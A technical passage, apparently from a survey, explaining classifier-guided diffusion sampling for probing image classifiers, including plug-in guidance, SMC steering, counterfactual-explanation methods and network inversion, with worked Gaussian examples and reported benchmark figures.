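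In the two-Gaussian example, the correct push near pure noise is $a$ times the distance from the prior's mean to the target's mean. The posterior has mean 2, and the sharpened posterior with $s=10$ has mean 2.19, so the correct push grows only from $2a$ to $2.19a$. Guidance increases it to $20a$. Numerically integrating the deterministic sampler with $s=10$ gives a median sample of about 4.6, with the middle 68% of samples between 4.1 and 5.1. The sharpened posterior has a median of 2.1, with the middle 68% between 1.3 and 3.1. Only about 0.5% of the true class lies above 4.6, so guidance produces extreme members of the class and packs them closely together. The stochastic sampler overshoots less because its fresh noise gradually erases the effect of early pushes.

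In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive a similar pair of effects for classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between a conditional and an unconditional diffusion model instead of using an external classifier. In their Gaussian-mixture model, guidance magnifies class-specific features and concentrates samples around the sample generated from all-zero noise. They found both effects in large pretrained image models, though the concentration was limited.

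*REG* (2025) argues that the usual account scales the distribution at each noise level separately, when it should scale the joint distribution over the whole denoising path. Scaling the joint distribution would also change the distribution of the starting noise to one that is generally unknown and intractable to sample. Someone examining a classifier therefore cannot take the frequency of a feature among samples at a large $s$ as its frequency under the sharpened posterior.

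### When an accurate classifier gives poor gradients

Guidance uses only the classifier's gradient, which isn't trained directly because the training loss depends only on the classifier's probabilities. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) raises the concern that classifier guidance amounts to a gradient-based adversarial attack, changing the image to raise the classifier's score without necessarily adding anything a person would recognise. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. This is reassuring about their classifier but doesn't show which others are safe to use.

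*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) shows that low cross-entropy alone does not guarantee accurate gradients. Its counterexample multiplies the true class probability by $1+\delta\sin(nx_1)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate of the input. This changes the probability by a fraction of at most $\delta$, but changes the gradient of the log probability by up to about $n\delta$. With $\delta=1/n$, increasing $n$ makes the classifier as accurate as one likes, but the gradient error does not shrink.

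In a test on 50-dimensional Gaussian inputs with two classes, the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities fell from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ as $n$ rose from 10 to 1,000. The mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.343, nearly twice the mean square of the true gradient. With a taller ripple, $\delta=1/\sqrt n$, the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300 even though the KL divergence still fell.

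The positive result from Sahu and colleagues requires the classifier to be smooth. Noise blurs the data, so the true label probabilities given a noisy input cannot change too abruptly, and the classifier must obey similar limits on its slope and curvature. If it does, and its KL divergence is $\varepsilon^2$, then the mean squared gradient error is at most of order $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. (This omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on the noise level and on how common the class is.) They also prove that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the best possible. The rate is slow, since cutting this error bound by a factor of 10 requires cutting the KL divergence by a factor of 100. They acknowledge that typical deep networks may violate some of the conditions.

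Their test on MNIST compares two noise-aware classifiers that differ only in their activation functions. One uses GELU and tanh, which are smooth, and the other uses ReLU and Hardtanh, which have kinks. The two had almost the same accuracy (0.867 and 0.861) and cross-entropy (0.4013 and 0.4018). The smooth classifier had smaller gradients, and a separate classifier trained on clean digits recognised the intended digit in more of the samples that the smooth classifier guided. This fits the theory, but the test covers only one pair of networks, and changing the activations may affect more than smoothness.

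### Overconfident guiding classifiers

A guiding classifier can also become too confident early in sampling. The gradient of the log probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches one, so a classifier that is already confident about a partly denoised image provides almost no guidance. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that the classifier's confidence was near-perfect through most of the sampling process for the most confident quarter of their samples.

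One of their remedies is to fine-tune the noise-aware classifier for calibration, so that predictions made with, say, 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. On 10,000 ImageNet samples at 128 by 128 pixels, FID improved from 6.15 to 5.94 and precision from 0.77 to 0.79, while recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66. The gain is small and could just reflect the usual trade-off between precision and recall.

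It is also doubtful that calibration is the cause. The loss they add compares the confidence $\hat p$ of each prediction with $a=1$ if the prediction is right and $a=0$ if it is wrong:

$$\sqrt{(\hat p-a)^2+\beta}$$

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, but this loss treats each prediction separately. Suppose 70% of a group of similar predictions are right. If the smoothing constant $\beta$ is small, the average loss is lowest when the confidence is close to 1, not at 0.7, so this term by itself rewards overconfidence.

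Their other remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a penalty during sampling. The penalty compares the classifier's output with a fixed distribution that gives the target class about 10% and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes. It discourages samples to which the classifier assigns a much higher target-class probability than that. The best version reduced FID from 2.19 to 2.13 on 50,000 samples and raised recall from 0.58 to 0.60, with precision unchanged at 0.79. These runs used an ordinary ResNet-101 on Tweedie's estimate, the approach of the next section. A penalty like this changes the target distribution, so sampling no longer approximates the posterior, even if the samples look better.

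### Reaching rare members of a class

Guidance favours typical members of a class, so reversing it is one way to find unusual ones. In *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026) start from a class-conditional diffusion model and subtract the noise-aware classifier's gradient where standard guidance would add it. This alone tends to ruin the images, so they add a second gradient that raises the same classifier's probability for the class on Tweedie's estimate of the clean image. They normalise both gradients so that neither dominates at any step, and set their strengths with two scales.

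On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the results were:

| Method | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional model, no guidance | 2.08 | 0.629 |
| Standard classifier guidance | 5.48 | 0.529 |
| Earlier rare-sample method with extra trained networks | 5.70 | 0.681 |
| Singh and colleagues, two settings | 3.04 and 4.23 | 0.652 and 0.670 |

The new method gets most of the earlier method's recall at a better FID, without training additional networks. Compared with no guidance, though, it raises recall by only 0.02 to 0.04 and worsens FID. Neither metric measures whether the unusual images still belong to the class.

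Reversed guidance may be more useful for interpretability than for image quality. It searches for images that the diffusion model treats as members of the class but that the classifier scores low for that class. Some of these could be images the classifier does not assign to the class at all, which samples from its class region never include. The search depends on what the diffusion model has learned about the class, which was a drawback earlier.

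### Which classifier the samples describe

All of these methods guide generation with a network built for the purpose. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier was the downsampling half of a diffusion network, trained on noisy ImageNet images with ImageNet labels. The samples reflect this guiding classifier rather than another classifier someone may want to study, such as a ResNet already in use, because the guiding classifier learns to predict the dataset's labels from noisy images and its training doesn't involve the other classifier.

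The two-Gaussian example shows how misleading this can be. The previous section compared a subject classifier with its boundary at 0 and a worse one with its boundary at 1. Guidance at scale 1 from a perfect noise-aware classifier trained on the true labels produces $N(2,1)$, whichever of the two is under study. This distribution puts about four times as many samples below 1, where the worse classifier rejects them, as that classifier's own posterior does. Discarding samples that the classifier under study rejects would remove these. It would not recover images that only the classifier under study assigns to the class, because the guiding classifier steers samples away from them.

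Deriving the noise-aware classifier from the subject avoids this problem. The procedure draws clean images from the prior, records the subject classifier's probabilities for each, adds noise, and trains the new network to predict those probabilities from the noisy image. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the subject's probabilities over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Guidance needs exactly this average, so with perfect training, guidance at a scale of 1 samples from the subject's own posterior. Training on the subject's hard labels instead gives the cut-off prior, and training on its probabilities raised to the power $s$ gives the sharpened posterior without the error described above.

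The derived network only approximates the subject classifier. The approximation is likely to be worst where the subject classifier behaves oddly on a small set of inputs, because few training images fall there. Those are often the inputs an investigator most wants to find. Running the finished samples through the subject classifier identifies any that it does not assign to the chosen class. This check does not find images that the subject classifier would assign to the class but the derived network missed.

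## Guiding generation with an ordinary classifier

Using the subject classifier during denoising removes the need for a second network, but that classifier was trained only on clean images. In *GradCheck* (2024), an ordinary image classifier scored 99.2% on clean validation images and 26.65% on images from all stages of the noising process. A classifier trained on noisy images scored 64.1% on the same noised images, even though many of them contain nothing recognisable. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier for one attribute of celebrity faces did no better than chance before the noising process was a quarter complete. When they used its gradients on noisy images directly, the gradients pushed the images so far off the denoising path that sampling failed.

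### Classifying the denoised estimate

The common remedy is to give the classifier Tweedie's estimate of the clean image, written $\hat x_0(x_t)$, instead of the noisy image. This is plug-in guidance, and each step works as follows:

1. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ and compute $\hat x_0(x_t)$.
2. Run the subject classifier on $\hat x_0(x_t)$ to get $\log p(c\mid\hat x_0)$.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier and then through the diffusion model, which gives the gradient with respect to $x_t$.
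4. Use this gradient in place of the noise-aware classifier's gradient in the guided step.

The detour through the diffusion model takes a lot of memory, but it does useful work. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the image is not shrunk, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid\hat x_0)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}\log p(c\mid\hat x_0)$$

The covariance describes how the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ differ from one another. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by it weakens the gradient in directions where those images hardly vary. With a perfect denoiser, this would remove much of the static that the raw gradient adds.

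Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a well-known version of the method, assumes that all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ can be treated as a single image, their average (Pandey, Sofian and colleagues, 2025, *Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models*).

### How the plug-in value goes wrong

The two-Gaussian example shows how much this assumption matters. The prior is an equal mixture of $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, and the classifier is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4x)$. Add noise of variance 3, so that the two curves become $N(-2,4)$ and $N(2,4)$. The density of the right curve at $x_t$ is $e^{x_t}$ times that of the left one, so the true class probability is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_t)$. Tweedie's estimate is

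$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t}{4}+1.5\tanh\frac{x_t}{2}$$

and the plug-in probability is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4\hat x_0)$.

| Noisy value $x_t$ | True probability | Plug-in probability | True gradient | Plug-in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 3.3 |
| $0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| $1$ | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

In the row for $x_t=1$, there is a 73% chance that the clean value came from the right curve and is probably near $1.75$, and a 27% chance that it came from the left curve and is probably near $-1.25$. The classifier gives most values from the right curve a probability close to one and most values from the left curve a probability close to zero, so averaging its outputs gives 0.73. The plug-in method instead averages the clean values first, which gives 0.94, and then classifies that average. Since 0.94 is well inside the class region, the classifier's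 output is close to one, despite the 27% chance of the other class.

The same mistake distorts the gradient. At $x_t=-1$ the estimate is $-0.94$, where the log probability has a slope of almost 4. The estimate moves by 0.84 for every unit that $x_t$ moves, so the gradient with respect to $x_t$ is about 3.3. The true log probability changes much more slowly because 27% of the possible clean values already belong to the class. As the noise shrinks, the possible clean values get closer together and the two gradients converge.

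Plug-in guidance therefore pushes too hard on samples that are heading for the other class, then nearly stops once the estimate has crossed the boundary. Numerically integrating the deterministic sampler at a guidance scale of 1 gives samples with a median of about 2.3 and a middle 68% between 1.9 and 3.1. The posterior has a median of 2 and a middle 68% between 1 and 3. About 38% of the posterior lies below 1.7, but only about 2% of the plug-in samples do. The samples would all look like good members of the class, but few of them come from the part nearest the boundary.

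### Steadier gradients

Vaeth and colleagues measured how much the classifier's gradient changes between neighbouring noise levels when the underlying image and noise stay the same. Using Tweedie's estimate restored the classifier's accuracy, but its gradient still changed more abruptly than that of a noise-aware classifier. They therefore replaced each gradient with a moving average that weights the previous average at 99% and the new gradient at 1%. The average starts at zero, which keeps guidance weak during the earliest steps, when Tweedie's estimate is least reliable.

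On 64 by 64 pixel faces, this gave an FID of 13.9 against real images of the target class, better than the noise-aware classifier achieved at any guidance scale Vaeth and colleagues tried. On a synthetic dataset of sports balls, the share of samples that the classifier labelled as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%. The method also worked at 256 by 256 pixels with a diffusion model they had not trained, and over 99% of those samples received the target label.

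A stable gradient can still be wrong. In the two-Gaussian example, the plug-in gradient varies smoothly with both $x_t$ and the noise level, but at $x_t=-1$ it is four and a half times too large, and a moving average wouldn't correct that. The good FID doesn't rule out this kind of error, since FID may not register samples missing from a strip along one classifier's boundary.

### Optimising a correction at each step

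Plug-in guidance takes one gradient step per noise level, and the user has to guess how large it should be. Pandey and colleagues instead solve a small optimisation problem at each level. Their method, non-linear diffusion trajectory matching (NDTM), introduces a correction variable $u$ with the same shape as the image. For a classifier, the cost of a correction is

$$C(u)=-w\log p\bigl(c\mid\hat x_0(x_t+\gamma u)\bigr)+\kappa_t^2\|u\|^2+\tau_t^2\|\epsilon(x_t+\gamma u,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)\|^2$$

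where $\epsilon(\cdot,t)$ is the diffusion model's noise prediction. The term with the weight $w$ is the terminal cost, which is low when the classifier assigns the estimated final image to the class. The other two terms are penalties. One keeps the correction small, and the other keeps the noise prediction close to what it would have been without the correction. The number $\gamma$ sets how far a given $u$ moves the image, and $\kappa_t$ and $\tau_t$ follow from the noise schedule.

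At each noise level the algorithm does the following:

1. Set $u=0$ and store the noise prediction for $x_t$.
2. Run the diffusion model on $x_t+\gamma u$, compute Tweedie's estimate, and evaluate the cost.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient of the cost with respect to $u$, and update $u$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, between 2 and 15 in their experiments.
5. Take an ordinary denoising step from $x_t+\gamma u$.

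The penalties come from the KL divergence between the corrected step and the ordinary one. Both steps are Gaussians with the same variance, so their divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means. Each mean is a weighted sum of the noisy image and the predicted noise, so the correction enters once directly and once through the noise prediction. The sum of the two penalties must be doubled to guarantee an upper bound on the squared distance, because $\|a+b\|^2$ can be as large as $2\|a\|^2+2\|b\|^2$. Pandey and colleagues omit this factor of 2, but the omission makes little practical difference because the user tunes the penalty weights.

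The experiments with NDTM tested it on restoring damaged images, not on classifiers. On one ImageNet deblurring task, it reached an FID of 34.3, against 78.1 for the best competing method and 346.8 for DPS, which was unstable. Increasing the resolution of an ImageNet picture took 38 seconds with NDTM and 399 with DPS, largely because NDTM used at most 50 denoising steps and DPS used 1,000. It is less clear that the penalties improved the results. Image quality on the ImageNet deblurring task did fall when the terminal cost far outweighed them. But the settings listed for the same task on faces give both penalties a weight of zero, and NDTM still had a much lower FID there (14.2 against 64.6). In that case the gain must have come from the repeated small updates.

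Restoring an image is also easier than generating one of a chosen class, because a blurred photograph constrains almost every pixel of the answer and a label constrains very little. A classifier therefore leaves the optimiser much more room to find an image that achieves a low cost in an unintended way. NDTM's terminal cost still depends on Tweedie's estimate, so it is overconfident in the same way as plug-in guidance, and NDTM optimises against that overconfident estimate more thoroughly. The terminal cost can instead be a fiber loss, which measures how far the sample's features are from a particular set and gives the optimiser far less room.

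### Optimising the starting noise

In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues avoid the error in Tweedie's estimate more directly, by giving the classifier a finished image instead of the blurry estimate. Their method, direct optimization of diffusion latents (DOODL), runs the whole denoising chain, classifies the result, and adjusts the starting noise.

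Backpropagating through 50 denoising steps normally means storing the intermediate results of all 50, which they put at close to a terabyte of memory for a large model. They avoid this with EDICT, an earlier sampler of theirs that carries two copies of the image and updates each one using the other. Every update has an exact inverse, so the program can reconstruct the intermediate images on the way back instead of storing them. One round of DOODL has these steps:

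1. Run the full chain from the current starting noise $x_T$ to a finished pair of images.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on 16 random crops of each image, and average.
3. Backpropagate through the whole chain to $x_T$, and limit each entry of the gradient to a magnitude of at most 0.001.
4. Update $x_T$ with momentum and add a little fresh noise.
5. Average the two copies of the noise and rescale the result to the length of the original draw.

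The rescaling matters because Gaussian noise vectors in many dimensions nearly always have about the same length, and a diffusion model produces poor images from starting points whose length is very different.

Wallace and colleagues used DOODL to make Stable Diffusion generate bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types that it seldom gets right, guiding it with classifiers trained on those categories. Relative to unguided images, FID fell by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft, whereas plug-in guidance worsened FID by 6.1%, 0.3% and 13.7%, respectively. The improvements are small, and the prompt also included the category name, so the classifier was not the only source of information about the class.

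Guidance makes generation much slower. On one A100 graphics processor, an unguided image took 6 seconds and an image with plug-in guidance took 33. DOODL took 45 seconds per round for 10 to 50 rounds, or between 7 and 38 minutes per image.

DOODL is better regarded as an optimiser that finds an image in the class region near a given starting point than as Langevin dynamics, the interpretation Wallace and colleagues suggest. Langevin dynamics follows a gradient with added noise and, run correctly, draws samples from a known distribution. DOODL resembles it only loosely. For a deterministic chain $x_0=f(x_T)$, the posterior over starting noise is proportional to $N(x_T;0,I)\,p(c\mid f(x_T))$. Sampling from it requires the fresh noise to have a particular size relative to the gradient step, and DOODL's clipping, momentum and rescaling all break that relationship. DOODL's gradient also shrinks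 once the classifier is confident, so starting points whose images were originally outside the class may well end up not far inside the boundary. Plug-in guidance did roughly the opposite in the two-Gaussian example.

### Weighting and resampling many trajectories

NDTM and DOODL improve individual images but don't guarantee anything about how often each kind of image appears. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) provides such a guarantee by running many denoising trajectories in parallel, periodically discarding the unpromising ones and duplicating the promising ones, and tracking the weights needed to make the final distribution correct.

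*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* starts from the simplest version, which runs unguided trajectories to the end, weights each finished image by the classifier's probability, and resamples. This is exact in the limit of infinitely many trajectories, but for a rare class resampling mostly returns copies of the few images that belong to it. Weighting along the way spreads the selection over many steps. Let $h_t(x_t)$ be a guess at how promising a noisy image is. The plug-in value $p(c\mid\hat x_0(x_t))^s$ will do, and at $t=0$ it becomes the exact value $p(c\mid x_0)^s$. The algorithm is:

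1. Draw $M$ images of pure noise, called particles, and give each the weight $h_T(x_T)$.
2. Draw $M$ particles from the current set with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Move every particle one denoising step, with or without guidance.
4. Give each particle the new weight
$$\frac{h_{t-1}(x_{t-1})}{h_t(x_t)}\cdot\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}$$
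where $p$ is the density of the unguided step and $q$ is the density of the step actually used.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $t=0$, then resample once more.

When the weights along one trajectory are multiplied, every intermediate guess cancels, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Only $p(c\mid x_0)^s$ and the correction for guidance remain. The target is therefore the sharpened posterior with exponent $s$, which ordinary guidance does not sample from even with a perfect noise-aware classifier. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) state the general condition that the factors must multiply to the desired final weight, and call the approach Feynman–Kac steering. An earlier method, the twisted diffusion sampler, is the special case that moves the particles by plug-in guidance.

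The two-Gaussian example shows why a bad guess leaves the results correct on average but increases the number of particles needed. Suppose 100 particles sit at $x_t=-1$ when the noise has variance 3. About 27 of them would end up in the right curve. Their plug-in weight is 0.02, so only about two of the 100 survive in competition with particles of weight one. On average, 0.6 of the survivors reaches the right curve, where each receives a compensating weight of about 44. Since $0.6\times44\approx27$, the weighted count is correct on average. In most runs, however, no survivor reaches the right curve, and in a few runs one does and carries a very large weight. The worse the guess, the more particles a run needs to come close to the correct average.

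#### What the guarantee covers

Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, prove a bound on the error with $M$ particles. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$, so cutting it by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many particles. The rest does not shrink with more particles, because it comes from starting at pure Gaussian noise instead of the true noisy distribution, taking finite steps, and errors in the learned score and the intermediate weights.

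This pattern also held on a mixture of four Gaussians, where the right answer is known. As the number of particles grew, the error kept falling with exact denoising steps but levelled off with approximate ones. Disturbing a single step did less damage early in sampling than late, because the later steps partly erased the effect.

The remaining error is less of a problem for studying a classifier than it appears. Strasman and colleagues measure the distance to a target built from the true data distribution. If one instead defines the prior as whatever the diffusion model generates, errors from the learned score and the step size are part of the prior, not errors of the sampler. Weights that cancel as described above add no bias of their own. This leaves the error from having too few particles, which one can reduce by using more particles and more computation.

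#### What it costs

With eight particles and no gradients, Singhal and colleagues raised the share of toxic outputs from a text diffusion model from 0.3% to 64.7%. They suggest using such samples to train systems that recognise toxic text. They also report that, with three particles, a version of Stable Diffusion with 0.8 billion parameters followed prompts better than a fine-tuned model with 2.6 billion. These results show that SMC finds high-scoring samples, but not that it samples the target accurately. The guarantee of accurate sampling applies to large $M$ and gives little assurance at $M=8$. Singhal and colleagues also illustrate their method with the highest-scoring particle from each run, and always choosing that particle biases the samples towards higher scores than the target distribution would give.

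Resampling also complicates counting features. After several rounds, many of the particles descend from the same ancestor, so they share a layout and are not independent examples. Separate runs avoid this but multiply the computation. Subedi and colleagues combine guided steps with a kernel that approximates a standard Markov chain method and requires only the score and the reward. Moves of this kind can restore some variety among duplicates.

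Several other papers from 2026 change how, or how often, the weights are computed. *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models* (2026) corrects guided trajectories with weights based on Girsanov's theorem, which gives the ratio between the probabilities of a path under two random processes. The correction does not need the classifier's derivatives.

*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* judges a particle by denoising it to the end and scoring the finished sample, instead of using Tweedie's estimate. In the two-Gaussian example, a random completion from $x_t=1$ lands in the right-hand curve 73% of the time, so the classifier's average output over many completions is the correct 0.73. When the noise is high, each judgment takes a nearly complete run. The paper's test, on a problem simple enough to have a known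 density, scores particles at 51 points in time and uses 100,000 particles for each diffusion model it combines. Doing the same for photographs would be very slow.

*Value-Informed Schedule Trimming for Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo Guidance in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tries to reduce the computation that guidance requires. Each guided step needs a denoising step and a reward evaluation for every particle, plus a backward pass if the proposals use gradients. The best steps to guide depend on the task, so the method selects a limited number of them. It applies to discrete data such as text, but guiding image generation involves the same computations at each step.

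### Why ordinary gradients produce tiny changes

So far the gradient has been a poor summary of a reasonable classifier, but with real image classifiers it is often useless for a different reason. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that the logit changes at a rate of 0.01 for each of them. Changing every number by one shade out of 255, in whichever direction raises the logit, raises it by $196{,}608\times0.01/255\approx7.7$. This multiplies the odds of the class by about 2,200, although nobody can see the difference. The gradient points towards this kind of change because thousands of small, unrelated contributions add up.

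Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* when they guided a diffusion model with a Swin transformer, an accurate ImageNet classifier. The images hardly changed, even though the classifier received the denoised estimate. They attribute this to the classifier's gradients being noisier and less meaningful than those of an adversarially robust classifier, which is trained partly on images altered to mislead it. Such training penalises a network for reacting to faint patterns, so only larger and more coherent changes affect its output.

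The slightly altered images are not typical samples from the posterior, even though they lie in the class region. If one draws images from the prior and keeps those that the classifier accepts, almost none will contain a faint pattern aligned with the classifier's gradient. A guided sampler that produces mostly such images is therefore sampling the wrong distribution. The weights in SMC are meant to correct this, but they may not do so with a practical number of particles, so researchers have also tried to repair the gradient.

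### Borrowing gradients from a robust classifier

Augustin and colleagues developed DVCE to generate counterfactual explanations, which are small, realistic changes to a photograph that make a classifier assign it to another class. DVCE adds noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of a 200-step diffusion process, then denoises it with an unconditional diffusion model. Each denoising step follows one gradient that raises the target class's probability and another that keeps the denoised estimate close to the photograph. They rescale both gradients to a fixed length, which let them use the same settings for every image and classifier.

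For an ordinary classifier, DVCE adds a step called cone projection. Let $v$ be the gradient of the subject classifier and $w$ the gradient of a robust classifier for the same class. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the method uses $w$. Otherwise it computes

$$u=\cos30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$, and uses $\langle u,w\rangle u$. The vector $u$ lies on the edge of a cone around the subject's gradient, on the side nearest to $w$. A small step along it still raises the subject classifier's probability. Augustin and colleagues describe the result as always having this property, but their formula has an exception. If $v$ and $w$ are more than 120° apart, $\langle u,w\rangle$ is negative and the step goes backwards. Gradients of unrelated functions in so many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular,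 so this is probably rare.

When the two gradients are perpendicular, the combined direction is 0.87 parts subject gradient and 0.5 parts robust gradient, so the subject classifier supplies three quarters of its squared length. It may supply less of what people see, because its share could be mostly faint static that the next denoising step removes, while the robust classifier's share could be stripes, ears and fur. Replacing the subject classifier with a random one would help to separate the two contributions.

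Augustin and colleagues obtained their main results for DVCE with a robust subject classifier and no cone projection, so these results do not show how well DVCE works with an ordinary classifier. DVCE reached an average FID of 17.6 and a mean confidence of 0.93. A method that edits pixels directly, without a diffusion model, scored 25.6 and 0.95, and an earlier diffusion method, Blended Diffusion, scored 27.9 and 0.83. In a study with 20 participants, people judged the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% for the pixel-editing method and 38.7% for Blended Diffusion. They judged 34.7% of DVCE's images realistic, compared with 52.2% for Blended Diffusion.

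The evidence for cone projection itself consists of example images. In one, the task was to turn a ringlet butterfly into a monarch. The Swin transformer's own gradient made barely visible changes and reached a confidence of 0.47, while the projected gradient produced a recognisable monarch and reached 0.98.

### Editing a masked region instead

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that a robust helper obscures what the subject classifier contributes. Their method, ECED, uses no helper. It works in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a compressed representation where a small change usually alters something visible, such as texture or shape, instead of individual pixels.

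1. Compute a heat map of the regions that matter most for the photograph's current label, and turn it into a mask by keeping everything above a threshold of 0.5.
2. Adjust the latent code and Stable Diffusion's decoder so that the area outside the mask survives compression unchanged.
3. Add a little noise to the latent code, denoise it with a prompt for the new class, decode the image, and classify it.
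4. Backpropagate the classifier's loss to the latent code, set the gradient to zero outside the mask, and update the code.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Luu and colleagues prove that deleting part of a gradient leaves a direction less than 90° from the original, so a small enough step still lowers the loss. Progress is slower because the background no longer contributes. Luu and colleagues consider this an advantage because more of the change must occur in the object. In a test on 100 images, all reached the new label with a threshold of 0.5, and 95% did with a threshold of 0.7, which gives a smaller mask.

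Their comparison on ImageNet covers three pairs of similar animals:

| Pair of classes | Reached the new label: DVCE | Reached the new label: ECED | FID: DVCE | FID: ECED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 83.0% | 98.5% | 124.9 | 63.1 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 100% | 100% | 122.3 | 47.0 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 100% | 100% | 163.2 | 44.3 |

The table makes ECED look better than it should. The two methods were explaining different classifiers, since the DVCE figures are for a Swin transformer with cone projection and the ECED figures are for a ResNet-50. FID here measures the distance from the original photographs, so a method that leaves most of each photograph unchanged will score well almost automatically. Augustin and colleagues had already warned about this. ECED is also slower, at about 150 seconds per image against 52 for DVCE.

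The prompt is a more serious problem. Luu and colleagues removed the robust classifier but gave the name of the new class to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, so any spots that appear on the cougar may come from that model. Their objection to DVCE therefore applies at least as strongly to their own method when the goal is to find out what a classifier has learned. An empty prompt would be a fairer test, though the changes might then be much less convincing.

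### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods in this section. The times come from different tasks, so they indicate only rough magnitudes.

| Method | Gradients needed | Cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in guidance | Classifier and denoiser | One backward pass per step; 33 s per image, against 6 s unguided | Overconfidence at high noise, which can empty the area near the boundary |
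| Plug-in guidance with a moving average | Classifier and denoiser | About the same | The same overconfidence, with steadier gradients |
| NDTM | Classifier and denoiser | 2 to 15 backward passes per step | Optimises the same overconfident value more thoroughly |
| DOODL | Classifier and the whole denoising chain | 45 s per round, for 10 to 50 rounds | Searches for one image instead of sampling a distribution |
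| SMC, unguided steps | None | One trajectory per particle, plus classifier runs | Too few particles, especially for rare classes |
| SMC, guided steps | Classifier and denoiser | One guided trajectory per particle | Too few particles, though a good guide reduces the number needed |
| DVCE with cone projection | Classifier, robust classifier and denoiser | 52 s per image | Features from the robust classifier; stays near one photograph |
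| ECED | Classifier, decoder and latent denoiser | 150 s per image | Features from the text prompt; changes only the masked area |

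## Training a generator for one classifier

Guidance starts from scratch for every image. Anyone who needs thousands of images for one classifier can instead train a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a requested class into an image. Training adjusts the generator until the subject classifier assigns the generated images to the requested classes. After that, producing an image only requires running the generator.

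### Network inversion

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, call this approach network inversion, and Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, describe a fuller version. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector $z$ and a conditioning vector $P$ that encodes the requested class.
2. Run the generator on both to get an image.
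3. Run the subject classifier on the image to get its class probabilities $Q$.
4. Compute a loss, backpropagate it through the classifier to the generator, and update only the generator.

The simplest conditioning is a plain label, but Suhail and colleagues found that it gave too little variety. They replaced it with a vector $P$, made by drawing one standard normal number per class and applying the softmax, so that $P$ is a probability distribution. The position $k$ of its largest entry is the requested class. Two requests for a "3" almost never use the same vector, and the generator has to learn that the position of the largest entry determines the class.

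Halfway through the generator, they also add a square matrix with ones along row $k$ and column $k$ and zeros elsewhere. This matrix identifies the class that the vector was meant to disguise, so any gain in variety probably comes from the changing probabilities.

For a batch of $N$ images, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)-\beta\log Q_k+\frac{\gamma}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(h_i,h_j)+\frac{\eta}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(G_{ij}-\mathbb 1[i=j]\bigr)^2$$

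The first two terms are averaged over the batch. The vector $h_i$ holds the features of image $i$ in the classifier's last layers, and $G_{ij}=h_i\cdot h_j$. The Greek letters in front are weights the user chooses.

The second term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the requested label a high probability. Used alone, it leads to mode collapse, where the generator produces nearly the same image every time. This happens because the term doesn't reward variety, so one high-scoring image per class is enough to make the cross-entropy small.

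The KL term asks the classifier's probabilities to match the whole conditioning vector, so different vectors require different images. But it still allows the generator to ignore $z$ and produce a single image for each vector. It also conflicts with the cross-entropy. Together the two terms are lowest when

$$Q_i=\frac{\alpha P_i+\beta\,\mathbb 1[i=k]}{\alpha+\beta}$$

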